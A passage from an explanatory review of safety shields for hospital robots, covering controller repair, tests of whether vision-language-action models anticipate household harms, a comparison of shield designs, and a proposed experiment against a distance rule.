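The diagnosis is less convincing than the repair. A car that arrives within 110 steps can pass through at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the 153 changes had no effect on its run. Halpern and Pearl's definition requires a cause to contain nothing superfluous, and Lu and colleagues claim to have proved that theirs meets this requirement. The superfluous changes probably remain because their algorithm goes through the cells only once, so it does not return to changes that later become unnecessary. A hospital could use such a repair, but it should not treat the 153 cells as a list of the controller's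 mistakes.

The random search can also miss a repair that exists. After 3,838 failures in a row, Lu and colleagues would conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all tables work. But there are 20²⁵² tables, so an enormous number of them could still work.

The method needs a deterministic simulator, and it repairs the controller for only one starting state. A robot that no longer hits a visitor who is 4 m away might still hit one who is 3 m away. Repair also comes too late for the first person hurt, unless engineers find the injury in simulation before the robot enters the building. The method is probably best used at that stage, when a repair can take hours because nobody is waiting for the robot to move.

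### Whether robot foundation models foresee injuries

A shield would need to intervene less often if the robot's controller anticipated harm. Many new robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* argues that these models do not represent the consequences of their actions and have no way to abstain from acting. It therefore treats the model's output as proposals that other software must check.

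In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) tested three such models, VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA, on 1,506 videos of robots causing harm in the home, for example by dropping a mug, starting a kitchen fire or stabbing a person. Each model saw a single frame with the instruction "complete the household task". Vo and Phung then reconstructed the scene in a simulator and checked whether the model's first movement took the gripper towards the danger.

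In one set of 1,200 videos, all three models mostly moved towards the danger. In the other set, which had 306 videos, two of them did the same, while X-VLA moved towards the danger, away from it and sideways about equally often.

Vo and Phung also looked for warning signs inside the models by measuring how abruptly their internal representations changed from frame to frame. The changes grew as the harm approached. In the smaller set, this growth disappeared once they compared frames from the same second of each video. It remained in the larger set, though part of the effect near the harm came from movement or other changes in the picture.

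This is weak evidence that the models ignore danger, because the tests made no comparison with calm scenes. A gripper may move towards a broken mug because it was already heading for the table, or to pick up the pieces. Still, the tests give no good reason to think that the models predict harm. They also do not measure whether a model can predict that its own next movement will injure somebody, which a causal prohibition requires.

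Recent safeguards for these models check further ahead than the next movement, but not necessarily for indirect harm. Römer and colleagues' 2025 filter checks whether the arm could touch a person while moving, so it would approve a push that sends a bottle rolling off the table. The subtitles of *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) and *ShieldVLA* (2026) refer to "feasible" futures and "feasibility". In safe control, a state is usually called feasible if the robot can remain safe from then on. A feasibility check of this kind covers the cart only if the engineer counts a cart hitting a person as unsafe.

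### Comparing the options

Nobody appears to have tested these options side by side on indirect injuries, so the table is based on how each one works.

| Option | Harms it misses | Needless stops | Computing time | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | Carts, exits and startled people, unless the rule has terms for them | Many, near people who are in no danger | Negligible | A top speed |
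| Forbid every possible injury by listed routes | Routes that are not on the list | Most | Low for one cart, more for chains of objects | A top speed |
| Limit the probability of causing injury | Reactions the model gets wrong, and two robots acting together | Few, if the model is accurate | 30 s per decision in the example | How often people react, and how |
| Penalise lost options | Harm that restricts nobody's movement or that the task outweighs | Few | Too long for real-time use at present | Their next movements |
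| Repair the controller | The first injury, and other starting states | None while the robot is working | 1.4 to 2.5 hours for the last stage of one repair | A simulator that includes their reactions |

A hospital can combine these methods. The shield could use a distance rule that also covers released carts and blocked exits, since those conditions are quick to check. Engineers could then use simulated injuries to repair the controller overnight. A probability limit is most attractive when the robot might startle people, because no distance rule distinguishes a dangerous jump from a harmless one, but it requires more knowledge of how people react than the other methods do.

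### A test against the distance rule

To find out whether a causal condition is worth the extra effort, researchers could test the same robot with two shields, one with a probability limit and one with a distance rule. The distance rule should include terms for rolling carts and exits, so that it doesn't do worse merely because it leaves them out. Half the simulated scenes should put the robot close to people it cannot hurt, and half should put it far from people it could injure through a cart, a doorway or a sudden stop.

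The simulated people should react as volunteers did in recorded trials that the designers of the causal shield have not seen. If the simulated people instead follow the shield's own model, the test cannot show whether that model correctly predicts how real people react.

Each shield has a setting that makes it more or less cautious, so comparing them at only one setting each would be misleading. The researchers should vary both settings and compare injuries at equal delivery times. The causal condition is better if it allows fewer injuries at every delivery time that the hospital would accept. They would need about 2,300 scenes per shield at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in injuries from 2% to 1% of scenes.

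They should then repeat the test with people who jump ten times as often as the shield's model predicts. If the causal shield now allows more injuries than the distance rule, a hospital should keep the distance rule until it has measured how its own staff and visitors react.
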